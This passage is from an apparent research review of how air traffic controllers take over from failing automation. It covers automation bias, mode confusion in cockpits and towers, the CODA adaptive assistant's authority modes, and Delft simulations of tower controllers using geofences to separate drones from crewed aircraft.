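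Users of the lower-degree version more often intervened when two aircraft would have missed each other anyway, and they trusted the automation less. The two groups did not differ significantly in workload, fatigue or engagement with the task.

These results support the lumberjack hypothesis on the speed of recovery but not on its success. The cause is unclear because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. The higher-degree group may have lost track of the traffic, or the other group may have benefited from spending the whole session judging which pairs would conflict, the skill needed when the automation misses a conflict.

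### Workload, fatigue and trust before a failure

Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether a person's state predicts how well they will take over. Every three minutes, they paused the task and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from one to ten. For each failure, they compared the average of the student's two preceding ratings with the student's overall average.

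When students rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. The odds were also lower by a factor of 1.40 for a one-point rise in fatigue, but higher by a factor of 1.36 for a one-point rise in trust. Across the two groups, none of these ratings predicted how quickly students intervened.

Odds differ from probabilities. A student who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts has odds of four to one. One extra point of workload would reduce that 80% to about 70%, and one extra point of fatigue would reduce it to 74%. One extra point of trust would raise it to 84%.

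These effects cannot be added together, because Griffiths and colleagues analysed each rating separately, and workload and fatigue tended to rise together. The ratings may also reflect how busy the traffic was. The automation missed the same six conflicts for every student, so if one came during a busy period, students would have reported more workload and also had more aircraft to search through.

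The results were less consistent when the researchers analysed the two groups separately. Higher workload lowered the odds of success in both groups, but changes in fatigue and trust predicted success only in the lower-degree group. In the higher-degree group, students intervened 3.4 seconds faster for each point their engagement was above average.

The group's earlier study, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), used the same higher-degree automation with another 102 students. Rising trust slowed their interventions, by almost ten seconds per point among the more trusting students. Rising fatigue sped up interventions among the less tired students, and workload had no effect. None of these three findings held in the higher-degree group of 2025.

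Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the 2025 students' higher fatigue and workload may explain part of the discrepancy. A control unit still could not yet use such ratings to decide when a controller is fit to take over, because two very similar experiments produced conflicting results on whether fatigue or workload matters and whether growing trust is a danger sign.

### Complacency, automation bias and calibrated trust

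Complacency leads people to check automation too rarely. Automation bias means giving the machine's output more weight than other evidence, which leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a tower controller relies on a conflict detector and overlooks a drone it failed to detect. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, such as a suggestion to send a helicopter to a height where a drone is flying. Checking more often can correct complacency, but it will not help a controller who looks at the traffic and still believes the software.

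The aim is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the automation's reliability. In the 2025 experiment, a well-calibrated student would have expected the automation to miss about one conflict in five. Trust can also be calibrated to circumstances. A controller might learn that the drone software predicts paths badly in strong wind, and check it more closely on windy days. The students could not learn such patterns because the failures had no visible cause.

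Griffiths and colleagues use calibration to explain why rising trust went with better recovery, suggesting that students who gave higher trust ratings had become better at predicting what the automation would do. This is plausible for the lower-degree version, which followed a simple rule. Anyone who understood the rule could tell that the automation had made an error if it didn't highlight two converging aircraft at the same height. But the researchers measured students' trust in the automation, not how accurately they could predict its errors, so the explanation remains untested.

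A single failure can also reduce trust in the automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people who believe that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all lost more trust after an error than other people did. A controller with this belief might hardly check the drone software for months and then, after one bad reroute, check every drone and neglect the airliners.

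### What students can tell us about controllers

Student experiments are useful partly because they can be large, whereas few control centres could spare 204 controllers. Researchers can also make the same automation fail in the same way for every participant. Comparing two groups of students can show how the design of automation affects recovery, even if both groups are much slower than professionals would be.

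Professional controllers should handle automation failures better than students in some respects. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, found that participants who were better at detecting conflicts by hand intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed. Controllers have far more of this skill than students with an hour's training. However, manual skill left much of the variation in performance unexplained, so skilled controllers will not necessarily supervise automation well.

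In other respects, the experiment was easier than real work. The automation missed one conflict in five, which gave students a reason to stay suspicious. If a tower's drone software made 200 reroutes a day and failed in one of every 10,000, it would fail once every 50 days, and an individual controller would see even fewer failures. People often miss the first failure they encounter and get better at detecting later ones. Average performance over six failures in 90 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how a controller would respond to the first failure in several months, although drills might make that failure less of a surprise.

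The students also had little to do once they had found a conflict. They did not have to choose between a turn and a climb, wait for a gap on the radio or check that a pilot had understood. The 12.1 seconds therefore relate mainly to noticing and understanding the problem. The experiment does not show whether more automation also slows the later steps.

The difference between the groups is a better guide to how professional controllers would perform than the absolute times are. The effect plausibly runs in the same direction for them, but a designer could not use the exact number of seconds as a safety margin.

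### Controllers with faulty tools

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* tested professional controllers with automation that malfunctioned. Twenty controllers from the French civil aviation school in Toulouse took part, but technical problems spoiled the data from three. The controllers handled dense en-route traffic for 24 minutes, with more than 15 aircraft at a time and up to three conflicts at once.

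For the first eight minutes, the controllers had a high degree of automation. One tool slightly changed the speeds of conflicting aircraft and marked them with a clock symbol. Others listed upcoming conflicts and warned when an aircraft strayed from its planned path, and 60% of the flights could receive instructions by data link. The controllers then worked without these tools for eight minutes, with roughly the equipment they use today. For the last eight minutes, the tools came back with faults. The conflict solver marked aircraft as handled but did nothing about them, and the conflict detector displayed nonsensical predictions.

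The controllers' satisfaction with their own work, an expert observer's ratings and a combined performance index did not differ significantly between the three phases. The researchers suggest that controllers try to do their best whatever the situation.

However, the study could easily have missed a problem with taking over. The researchers did not report how many conflicts controllers missed or how long they took to resolve them. Instead, they scored each controller by dividing an expert's rating by the controller's own rating, and then by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. If the expert rates two controllers equally and both answer equally fast, the one with a self-rating of two gets twice the score of the one with a self-rating of four. A slow answer also lowers the score, even though the controller may have been sensibly dealing with a conflict first.

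A bigger problem is that everyone had the malfunctions last, after 16 minutes of practice. By this index, only 16% of the controllers' worst moments came in the malfunction phase, compared with 42% in each of the other two. The controllers had also just spent eight minutes working without the extra tools, so they were fully in the loop when the faults began. The study therefore did not test the situation the lumberjack hypothesis describes, in which automation fails after working well for a long time.

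### What 12 seconds could cost near a runway

In en-route traffic, a delay of 12.1 seconds is often acceptable. If a controller can see a conflict eight minutes ahead, the delay uses 2.5% of the time available. Near a runway, controllers have much less time.

An airliner on approach at 140 knots covers 72 metres a second. If a drone flies towards it at 8 metres a second, the gap between them shrinks by about 970 metres in 12.1 seconds, the delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured. This is only an illustration, because they measured the delay with students and en-route traffic. The delay is also the difference between two versions of automation, not the time a whole takeover takes.

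Now suppose that the two aircraft are six kilometres apart when the drone fails to turn. They would meet in 75 seconds. The times for the individual steps are assumptions too:

| Step | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the drone has not turned | 20 seconds | 1,600 metres |
| Understand that it is not going to turn | 10 seconds | 800 metres |
| Choose to break off the landing | 5 seconds | 400 metres |
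| Instruct the pilot and hear the readback | 10 seconds | 800 metres |
| Wait for the airliner to climb and check that it does | 15 seconds | 1,200 metres |
| Total | 60 seconds | 4,800 metres |

The aircraft are 1,200 metres apart when the controller has confirmed the climb. If the controller takes 12.1 seconds longer to notice and understand the problem, that distance falls to about 230 metres.

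Noticing and understanding the problem takes half of the 60 seconds, and the controller can do little to shorten the pilot's response. An earlier warning would therefore help more than a faster radio call. At this closing speed, an alert one kilometre sooner would give the controller an extra 12.5 seconds, slightly more than the students lost with the higher degree of automation.

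## Mode confusion over who or what is directing an aircraft

An earlier alert helps only if the controller understands what the drone is doing. A controller with mode confusion can know the drone's exact position and still be wrong about who has to act next.

### Modes, mode errors and surprises

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and responds to input. In one type of airliner, pilots enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent on the same display, where 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who wants that angle but is in vertical speed mode descends about four times as fast as intended.

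A mode error occurs when a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Researchers first studied such errors on word processors and similar devices, which did nothing until the user pressed a key. Aircraft automation also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target height, so a pilot can make a mode error by failing to step in. Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that people who supervise such systems must know more about how the systems work and keep track of which mode is active.

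*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term "automation surprise" for when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The misunderstanding behind the surprise starts earlier, often without any sign of trouble. Crews usually discover it from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the height at which it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of it, and the feedback about its current and next actions is weak.

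Mode confusion is narrower than a loss of situation awareness. A controller who has not looked at a drone for five minutes has lost awareness of it, but may hold no false belief about who is directing it, and another look at the display will restore most of that awareness. A controller with mode confusion may already be watching the drone, and looking again will not help if the display looks the same in both modes. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting what it will do next.

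Tests of situation awareness can miss mode confusion. If a freeze probe covers only the drone's position and height, a confused controller can get full marks. To detect the confusion, the probe would also have to include questions about who or what is directing the drone and what would make the drone stop its current action.

### Twenty pilots and a Boeing 737

In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods tested how well 20 airline pilots understood the automation of the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot spent about an hour flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, while an instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built in events that would reveal whether pilots knew what the automation was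 doing, and asked questions during quiet stretches.

Most pilots managed routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but had far more trouble with unusual situations. Just before take-off, the pilots described how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines to take-off power, and if the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the throttle pushes them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the step of disconnecting it. Thirteen of them did not understand what the automatic throttle does during take-off, and the other three knew but did not apply this knowledge.

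Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The main display marked the loss only by removing some symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

The experiment shows that people can fly with automation for hundreds of hours without discovering what they do not understand about it. Some pilots said afterwards that they had never thought about the situations it tested. The figures do not measure how often pilots make mode errors in service, because the researchers chose situations that had already caused problems in a survey and during training, and the pilots described the aborted take-off rather than carrying it out.

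The 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore shows the danger of a mode change that nobody directly requested. In Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Outside that range, this would only have changed the target, but within it, the selection also switched the automation to a mode that idles the engines and controls speed by lowering the nose. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to regain power.

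### What carries over to controllers

All three conditions for an automation surprise can occur in a tower that supervises drones. The software reroutes drones without the controller's instruction, its choice depends on missions the controller may not know about, and a line on a map gives little indication of the reason. Barshi argues that controllers face the same problem as pilots. He asks for displays that show the automation's current state, any change about to happen, and any expected change whose conditions have not been met. But he supports his argument with examples from cockpits and everyday machines, not experiments with controllers.

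An airline pilot supervises one aircraft with many modes, some rarely used, whereas a controller would supervise many drones with a few modes each. The controller may therefore find it harder to remember which drone is in which mode than to learn what the modes do. A controller also cannot disconnect a drone's automation and fly it by hand, as a pilot can with an aircraft.

A controller may also notice a mistake later than a pilot would, because pilots can sometimes hear the engines or feel the aircraft move, while a controller depends on a symbol on a map. A drone flying at 8 metres a second covers 80 metres in ten seconds, but its symbol moves less than two millimetres on a map where one centimetre represents 500 metres.

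There is very little direct evidence from controllers. In the closest case, an automated flight in de Rooij's final experiment failed to climb, and most controllers were unsure why. However, they were aware of their uncertainty rather than holding a false belief. De Rooij did not measure how often controllers were wrong about who was directing a flight. The claims that people discover mode mistakes late, and that experienced users have gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of, therefore rest on cockpit studies. The percentages from those studies cannot be used as estimates for a tower.

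### Four states of one drone

An example based on Janisch's tower display shows how mode confusion could arise with drones. The controller can switch on geofences and can also tell a single drone to loiter (circle where it is until released). The table assumes a map that shows the drone's position and planned route but not who is directing it.

| State | Who directs the drone | What starts and ends it | What the map shows | Error if the controller believes it is in another state |
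|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following its automatic route | Drone traffic system | Starts when the flight begins or resumes; ends with a geofence, a command or a fault | Drone moves along its planned line | Believes it is loitering and sends a helicopter across the route ahead of it |
| Rerouting round a geofence | Drone traffic system, within the limits the controller has set | Starts when a geofence blocks the route; ends when the drone is past it or the geofence is off | Planned line bends round the geofence | Believes it is still on its old route and sends a helicopter into the new one |
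| Loitering on command | Controller | Starts with the controller's command; normally ends only when the controller releases the drone | Drone circles in one place | Believes the software is holding it and waits for it to leave by itself |
| Flying to an emergency landing site | The drone's own program | Starts with a fault such as a low battery; ends with the landing | Drone turns away from its planned line | Believes it is rerouting and relies on a new geofence or command to stop it |

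The most dangerous mistake is to misread why a drone is circling. It may be following a loiter command, or the software may have found no way round a geofence. When the geofence is switched off, a drone it was holding will continue on its way, but a drone on a loiter command will keep circling. Suppose the controller believes that a drone near the approach is loitering on the tower's command, when only a geofence is holding it. The controller switches off the geofence because the helicopter it protected has gone, and the drone flies across the approach in front of an airliner.

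A drone can also change state after the controller has stopped thinking about it. If its battery runs low while it is loitering, it leaves for the emergency site, even though the controller's last command was to stay. The risk is higher when several people can give commands. A controller who takes over the position may not know that a colleague ordered a drone to loiter. Sarter and Woods describe the same difficulty among people who share an automated system without having to agree on each input.

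A label beside each drone showing who is directing it would prevent the simplest of these errors. But a controller who reads "software" beside a circling drone still needs to know that removing the geofence will make it stop circling and move on. The label would also have to show what ends the drone's current state, such as "until geofence off" or "until released by tower". With 30 drones on the screen, that much text could hide the traffic, so a designer might show the text only for drones near a crewed aircraft.

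### Speaking to pilots and setting limits for software

Mixed traffic also requires controllers to direct piloted aircraft and software-controlled drones in different ways. A helicopter pilot told to hold clear of the approach can object or ask how long the wait will be. Software may comply with a geofence and still send the drone somewhere the controller did not intend, with no conversation to reveal the mismatch.

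Pilots in the Boeing 737 experiment made a related mistake 11 times, entering a new height or route but forgetting to activate the mode that would make the aircraft follow it. Five of the six trainees made nine of these omissions, and two of the 14 experienced pilots made one each. This suggests that practice helps, although six trainees are a small sample. Sarter and Woods compared using the automation with talking to another crew member, who would understand without further explanation that the aircraft should fly to the new target.

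A controller who alternates between radio calls and geofences could apply the habits of one to aircraft that need the other. They might switch on a geofence and treat the matter as settled, as they would after a correct readback, before the software has found a route for the drone. Or they might rely on a geofence to keep a helicopter out of an area, although it applies only to drones and nobody has told the pilot about it. Both errors are inferred from how the tools work. An experiment could test for them by having the same controller handle drones and piloted aircraft, and counting how often they give one type an instruction that suits only the other.

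### CODA's authority contracts

The European project CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), which ran from September 2023 to February 2026, tried to make such changes of control explicit. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for en-route controllers. When a controller is busy, CODA can take over routine tasks, such as preparing a handover to the next sector or a change of transponder code (the number that identifies an aircraft on radar). It may suggest a speed change to smooth traffic flow, but the controller handles any speed change needed to keep two aircraft apart, as well as all flights in a detected or suspected conflict.

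CODA has three modes. Each comes with what the researchers call an authority contract, a fixed rule about who may start a transfer of work and who can stop it:

| Mode | What CODA may do | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitor and inform | Keeps every task unless they assign it to CODA |
| Proactive-Light | Recommend that it take over a task | Must approve before CODA takes it |
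| Proactive-Strong | Start taking over a task and notify the controller | Can veto the transfer or take the task back before CODA carries it out |

Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes as a compromise. More modes would allow finer adjustment but make it harder to remember what each one permits. With only two, the controller could not tell a recommendation from an action CODA starts by itself.

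Three classes of trigger move CODA between modes: the traffic, the controller's task load, and an estimate of the controller's mental state from measurements such as brain activity or heart rate. CODA rates each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and for the near future, and combines the two ratings:

score = weight for now × current rating + weight for the future × predicted rating

The weights add up to one. If they are equal, traffic that is medium now and about to become high scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. CODA compares the highest of the three scores with a threshold for each mode. To keep CODA from switching back and forth between modes, the threshold for stepping up can be higher than the one for stepping down, and the score has to stay past the threshold for a minimum time. CODA may enter Proactive-Strong only if the estimate of mental state is reliable enough.

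One of these rules could itself surprise the controller. Traffic or task load alone can move CODA into Proactive-Light, but the transition rules also return it to Manual when its estimate of the controller's mental state becomes unreliable. According to another part of the paper, CODA may stay in Proactive-Light in that case, depending on the safety policy. Under the stricter rule, a loose sensor could cause CODA to withdraw help during a traffic peak, and the traffic could then cause it to resume helping.

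The display shows each flight as a card in either the controller's column or CODA's. When responsibility changes, the card moves to the other column and a short message gives the reason, such as high predicted traffic. The current mode stays visible, and lines on a timeline mark when each decision is due. Controllers can open a panel for a longer explanation, but those who tried the prototypes wanted only brief information during normal work.

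Eight experienced controllers who teach at the French civil aviation school and a few students helped develop the design in three workshops. Only two of the eight controllers reviewed the final version. They objected strongly to the five seconds allowed for a veto, saying that 10 would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan the traffic. They asked for a CODA symbol beside any value on the radar screen that the assistant had changed.

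Fifteen seconds may suit a routine task in an en-route sector, but it would be a long time near a runway. An airliner at 140 knots covers almost 1.1 kilometres in that time. Software that has to turn a drone away from the approach could not wait for a possible veto, so the controller would need to see the planned turn earlier or be able to reverse it afterwards. Veyrié and colleagues write that any use of their rules in conflict management would need its own hazard analysis and evidence.

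### Four controllers in Madrid

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports a trial of CODA with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. They spoke to simulated pilots by radio and handled traffic that rose gradually, fell gradually or peaked twice. For technical reasons, the prototype assigned whole flights, rather than individual support tasks, to the AI and marked each one with a yellow circle. At the low level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each assignment. At the high level, CODA assigned flights by itself and the controller could take them back.

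Vigilance and situation awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to learning the system and partly to having to monitor the flights the AI was managing. However, the CODA project's announcement of its final validation report lists workload among the improvements. The announcement covers several validation activities, which may explain the difference.

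The results provide little evidence about mode confusion. The controllers found responsibilities relatively clear, but Bonelli does not report how often they were wrong about who was managing a flight. The project assessed situation awareness with questionnaires, which would not detect a false belief. The yellow circle also only had to distinguish flights managed by the AI from all the others, whereas a label for drones would have to show whether a circling drone was waiting for a geofence to be lifted or for the tower to release it.

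## Experiments with tower controllers supervising drone traffic

Janisch and several colleagues at Delft used three simulations to observe how controllers cope with drones, more directly than cockpit studies can. In each simulation, licensed controllers used geofences to keep drones away from crewed aircraft around an airport. The three studies form the core of Janisch's dissertation.

| | Rotterdam, geofences only | Valencia (AURA project) | Rotterdam, test of limits |
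|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 controllers, 5 of them working in towers | 2 licensed tower controllers, not active at the time | 10 controllers, 6 of them working in towers |
| Tools | Geofences | Geofences and orders to single drones | Geofences, orders to single drones and a conflict detector |
| Crewed aircraft | Flew fixed routes | Took instructions from the controller | Flew fixed routes |
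| Length of runs | 5 minutes | 75 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Minimum distance | 600 metres horizontally | 1,000 metres horizontally or 500 feet vertically | 1,000 metres horizontally; for half the group, 500 feet vertically was also enough |
| Losses of separation | 9 | No count given | 17 |

### Geofences as the only tool

*Ecological Collaborative Interface for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Traffic Management and Tower Control* (Janisch, van Aken and Borst, 2022) describes the earliest simulation. The nine controllers came from the Netherlands and Spain, and took part from home through a web browser because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They had to keep every drone at least 600 metres from every crewed aircraft while adding as little as possible to the drones' flying time, especially on urgent missions.

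The display looked like a tower radar screen with a grid over it. The squares were one kilometre wide in some runs and one nautical mile wide in others. Controllers could click a square to switch on a geofence, and the drone software then routed drones around it. Selecting a drone showed its planned route, its mission and how far its battery would let it deviate.

Janisch and colleagues describe a typical sequence. A medical drone is about to cross the approach while an airliner is on its way in. The controller switches on two geofences across the approach, and the drone's route bends around them. The controller then receives a message about an emergency helicopter whose path leads past a delivery drone. The controller puts up a barrier, and the delivery drone circles where it is because it doesn't have enough battery to fly around it. When it is clear that the airliner will pass ahead of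 the medical drone, the controller removes one geofence from the approach, which cuts the medical drone's delay from one minute to 0.1 minutes.

In *Development and Testing of a Collaborative Display for UAV Traffic Management*, Van Aken, Janisch and Borst (2021) describe software that never moved a drone out of the way of a crewed aircraft by itself. They explain that this made the software subordinate to the controller. The software was easier to deal with as a result, but the controller had to do more.

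Most controllers used geofences to steer individual drones, usually to make a slow drone pass behind a faster aircraft, although the team had expected them to block off areas and leave the rest to the software. En-route controllers often do the same with airliners by giving them headings. Some participants also boxed drones in to make them wait. In one case, geofences along the extended runway centreline sent a drone on a long detour to the west. The controller then switched on several more to the north. These blocked the drone's way forward, so it circled near the runway and could cross after a departure.

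Briefly turning on a geofence to steer a drone made sense because the controller knew it would soon be off again, but the software planned as if it would stay on indefinitely. A geofence also applies to every drone whose route passes through it, so one meant for a single drone sometimes rerouted another, in some cases into a new conflict with a crewed aircraft.

Each controller completed eight runs, covering four kinds of traffic with both sizes of square. The 72 runs produced nine losses of separation, mostly among controllers who left less room for error. More than half involved emergency helicopters, which are less predictable than other flights. The display gave no warning of conflicts. Drones and crewed aircraft were closer together on average with the smaller squares. Most controllers had not noticed that the size changed, but when asked, they preferred the larger squares because those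 required fewer clicks.

Most participants also said they would have put urgent drones ahead of light aircraft flying under visual flight rules if they could have directed those aircraft. Their priorities were therefore closer to EASA's than to Janisch's rule that drones always give way.

Based on the results, the team proposed commands for individual drones, fixed corridors where drones could cross near the runway, a time limit on each geofence and a tool that predicts conflicts. They also wanted a simulation in which participants had crewed aircraft to direct. Participants with no other tasks had time to steer every drone, but they doubted they could keep this up alongside normal tower work.

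### Both jobs at once in Valencia

The next simulation added tower work. It took place in Madrid as part of AURA, a project in the EU's SESAR research programme that developed ways to move the boundary of drone airspace. Two controllers took turns in the tower and approach positions at a simulated Valencia Airport. Two pilots played the crews of all crewed aircraft and the supervisor of the drone fleet. Each traffic sample contained 20 to 34 crewed flights and about 185 drone flights.

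The tower controller gave takeoff and landing clearances by voice while also managing the drone airspace. The simulator had no view from the tower, so the team had controllers put flight strips, which record the details of each flight, in the right order. This was meant to take their eyes off the radar, as looking out of the window would.

Large blocks shaped around the usual routes of crewed aircraft replaced the uniform grid. The controller could open two corridors near the runway to let urgent drones cross, and could also order a single drone to take another route, circle or land immediately.

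Janisch identified two strategies. In the active strategy, the controller steers individual drones as they would crewed aircraft. In the passive strategy, the controller closes a volume of airspace ahead of time and relies on the software to keep drones out. One term controllers used for this was "activate and forget".

In the early runs, both controllers tended to close a corridor and then tell the approaching drones to circle or take another route. They did this because the software would otherwise plan a long detour around a corridor that was about to reopen. In later runs, and when crewed traffic was heavy, they more often just closed the corridor early. One said it was easy to forget the drones when there were many crewed aircraft, and that closing the airspace in advance was simpler.

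The passive strategy reduces the need to watch each drone but makes a single forgotten action more serious. The controller still has to remember to close the airspace. When busy, the controllers sometimes forgot to do so around critical areas and then had to steer drones out manually before a crewed aircraft arrived.

The controllers left most of the geofences unused. Drones stayed below 500 feet, and crewed aircraft stayed above that height except near the runway and helicopter landing sites, so the airspace layout already provided much of the separation that the geofences were meant to provide.

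Both controllers preferred the passive strategy as the standard method because it took less effort. They also asked the team to keep the tools to a minimum so that controllers would be less tempted to interfere with the software. The simulator added to this temptation because the software took a few seconds to calculate a new route, and the controllers could act sooner.

Two people are too few to show how controllers in general would behave. The passive strategy became more common with practice and with heavier traffic, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But the preference for steering drones does not seem limited to these two people. Janisch cites a study by Zou and Borst with twelve controllers and twelve drone experts, most of whom preferred active control to geofences.

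### A test of the limits

The last simulation was set in Rotterdam again, with ten volunteers from four European countries. Six worked in towers, two used to, and two were controllers without a tower rating. They again took part from home, completing seven five-minute training scenarios and then three 15-minute scenarios.

The team wanted to know whether controllers could use geofences to resolve conflicts at short notice, and whether the tower controller was the right person to do it. They also compared two separation rules. Five controllers had to keep drones at least 1,000 metres horizontally from crewed aircraft, whatever the difference in height, while the other five could instead keep them at least 500 feet apart vertically. The team expected the horizontal rule to be safer, because heights are uncertain near the ground and drones and aircraft fly at similar heights close to the runway.

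Drones flew no higher than 120 metres (about 394 feet), so any aircraft above 894 feet was at least 500 feet above them. An airliner on a three-degree approach descends through that height about 5.2 kilometres before touchdown. From there to the runway, a controller could not assume that height alone would keep it apart from drones.

The new display made the passive strategy easier. A controller could "paint" a whole area with geofences, close the airspace along a crewed aircraft's entire predicted path with one click, or open and close the crossing corridors in the same way. A conflict detector turned a square red when it predicted that a drone and a crewed aircraft would be in that square at the same time. The team told participants beforehand that the detector ignored height.

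Controllers could also tell a drone to circle, resume its flight, go to an emergency landing site or land immediately. They could not give it a new route, which had been possible in Valencia. They could steer a drone only by combining geofences with orders to stop and go.

Each scenario had five crewed aircraft and 20 to 22 drones. The crewed aircraft were airliners, light aircraft and, in two scenarios, an emergency helicopter that left the airport at low height and flew straight towards its destination. Most of the drones were on surveillance missions and could not leave a fixed corridor along their route. If a geofence blocked the corridor, the drone waited at the edge. The simulation included wind, which changed the drones' speed over the ground and could exhaust their batteries. A few drones had failures and flew to emergency sites.

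The team recorded the positions of all aircraft and every click, filmed the sessions and gave the controllers questionnaires after each run. If the controllers had done nothing, the three scenarios would have produced two, two and four conflicts.

### Seventeen losses of separation

The rule about height made no detectable difference. The controllers with the horizontal rule had nine losses of separation and the others had eight, and drone delays and the number of clicks did not differ significantly either. With five people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

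The total of 17 losses of separation was surprising because the controllers had no other work, traffic was average, and they reported high situation awareness. They still resolved most of the conflicts. The scenarios contained 80 planned conflicts across all ten controllers, so there was about one loss for every five planned conflicts, although some losses may have come from new conflicts that the controllers created.

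Light aircraft were involved in nine losses, helicopters in five and airliners in three, but helicopters made far fewer flights. Across all runs, there was one loss for every four helicopter flights, one for every seven light aircraft flights and one for every 23 airliner flights. This fits the earlier Rotterdam result and the controllers' view that low-flying helicopters and light aircraft were among the hardest to protect.

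Eleven of the 17 losses occurred in the scenario with four planned conflicts and no drone emergencies, so emergencies cannot be the main explanation.

Janisch calls the losses severe because every one broke both the horizontal and the vertical minimum, but they varied widely. In the worst, a surveillance drone and an emergency helicopter came within 46 metres horizontally and 19 feet vertically. In 12 of the 17, the recorded horizontal distance was more than 800 metres, which is short of the required 1,000 but not a near miss. Only four would have broken the 600-metre minimum from the earlier Rotterdam simulation. There is no official minimum, so the number of losses depends heavily on the limit the team chose.

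The 17 losses were also not independent. *Exploring the Limits of Uncrewed and Crewed Air Traffic Segregation* lists the distances for each. In the same scenario, four controllers had a loss between a light aircraft and a surveillance drone with identical figures, 852 metres horizontally and 47 feet vertically. A fifth controller had a loss at 811 metres with the same vertical distance. The light aircraft flew a fixed route, so the four identical results probably mean that those controllers let the drone fly as planned. One awkward encounter may therefore account for five of the 17 losses.

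### Conflicts that controllers noticed but did not resolve

The controllers usually had time to act. On average, they first looked into a conflict more than two minutes before the loss of separation. In two minutes, a drone flying at the simulated average of 24 knots covers almost 1.5 kilometres, which is more than the minimum separation distance.

The team measured those two minutes from the controller's first use of the display to gather information about the conflict. A click on a drone shows that the controller was looking at it, but they may not yet have decided that it was a problem. Even so, an earlier alert alone would probably not have prevented most of these losses. The team reviewed the recordings for the main cause of each one:

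| Main cause | Losses |
|---|---|
| The controller misjudged the distance | 7 |
| The controller relied on the conflict detector | 4 |
| Another conflict occupied the controller | 2 |
| The controller was unsure when a crewed aircraft would depart | 1 |
| The team could not establish the cause | 3 |

The display drew a ring around each crewed aircraft to mark the 1,000 metres, but the recordings did not show whether controllers used it. The controllers seemed more concerned with keeping the two paths from crossing, which is a weaker condition than keeping the aircraft 1,000 metres apart. Drones were also much slower than anything these controllers normally handle, which may have made it harder to judge how urgent a conflict was.

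In the four cases where controllers relied on the detector, they may have believed they had resolved a conflict when they had not. This is an omission error, a form of automation bias, and they made it even though they knew the tool's main limitation. To check the vertical distance, they had to compare the heights of the drone and the crewed aircraft on separate flight strips. If the detector compared only aircraft due in the same square, as the dissertation's description suggests, it could also miss two aircraft that were close together but in adjacent squares.

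In one of the other losses, the controller was attentive but watching the wrong aircraft. They were following a drone that they believed was in conflict with a crewed aircraft, but the detector was marking a different one. They realised the mistake with only a few seconds left, too late to prevent the loss.

Despite the losses, controllers rated their own safety performance highly on a five-point scale. They had removed most of the conflicts, and the ones they misjudged would not have felt like failures.

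### Steering drones or closing airspace

The team had designed the display for the passive strategy and intended controllers to give orders to single drones only as a last resort, but seven of the ten controllers used the active strategy. On average, controllers changed the active geofences 37 times in each 15-minute run, or once every 24 seconds. Janisch compares this with a concept for changing sector boundaries in en-route airspace, which allows at most one change every 20 minutes.

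The active strategy worked badly with these tools for the same reasons as before. A controller who placed one or two geofences in front of a drone could not be sure which way it would go, and small geofences left the software more ways around them. The new route could lead to another conflict, and other drones in the area also changed course. Correcting this took time away from the rest of the traffic.

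The results differed considerably between the two strategies:

| | Active strategy | Passive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 7 | 3 |
| Losses of separation | 16 | 1 |
| Controllers without a loss | 2 | 2 |
| Average interactions with the display per run | About 300 | About 100 |

These figures come from the dissertation. The 2024 conference paper reports no losses for the three passive controllers, but the dissertation's breakdown by participant lists one loss for one of them, between a light aircraft and a surveillance drone.

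Active controllers interacted with the display about once every three seconds, compared with once every nine seconds for passive ones. Controllers who interacted more did not always have more losses. The two busiest averaged almost 400 interactions per run, and one had three losses while the other had none. The controller with the most losses, five, averaged only about 200 interactions.

### How much the strategy explains

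Janisch suggests that safety might have been better if all ten controllers had used the passive strategy. This is plausible because there should be no drones in a large area that a controller has closed, so the controller doesn't have to judge whether a drone passing 852 metres from a light aircraft is far enough away. All five controllers who had a loss in that encounter, or what appears to be the same one, used the active strategy.

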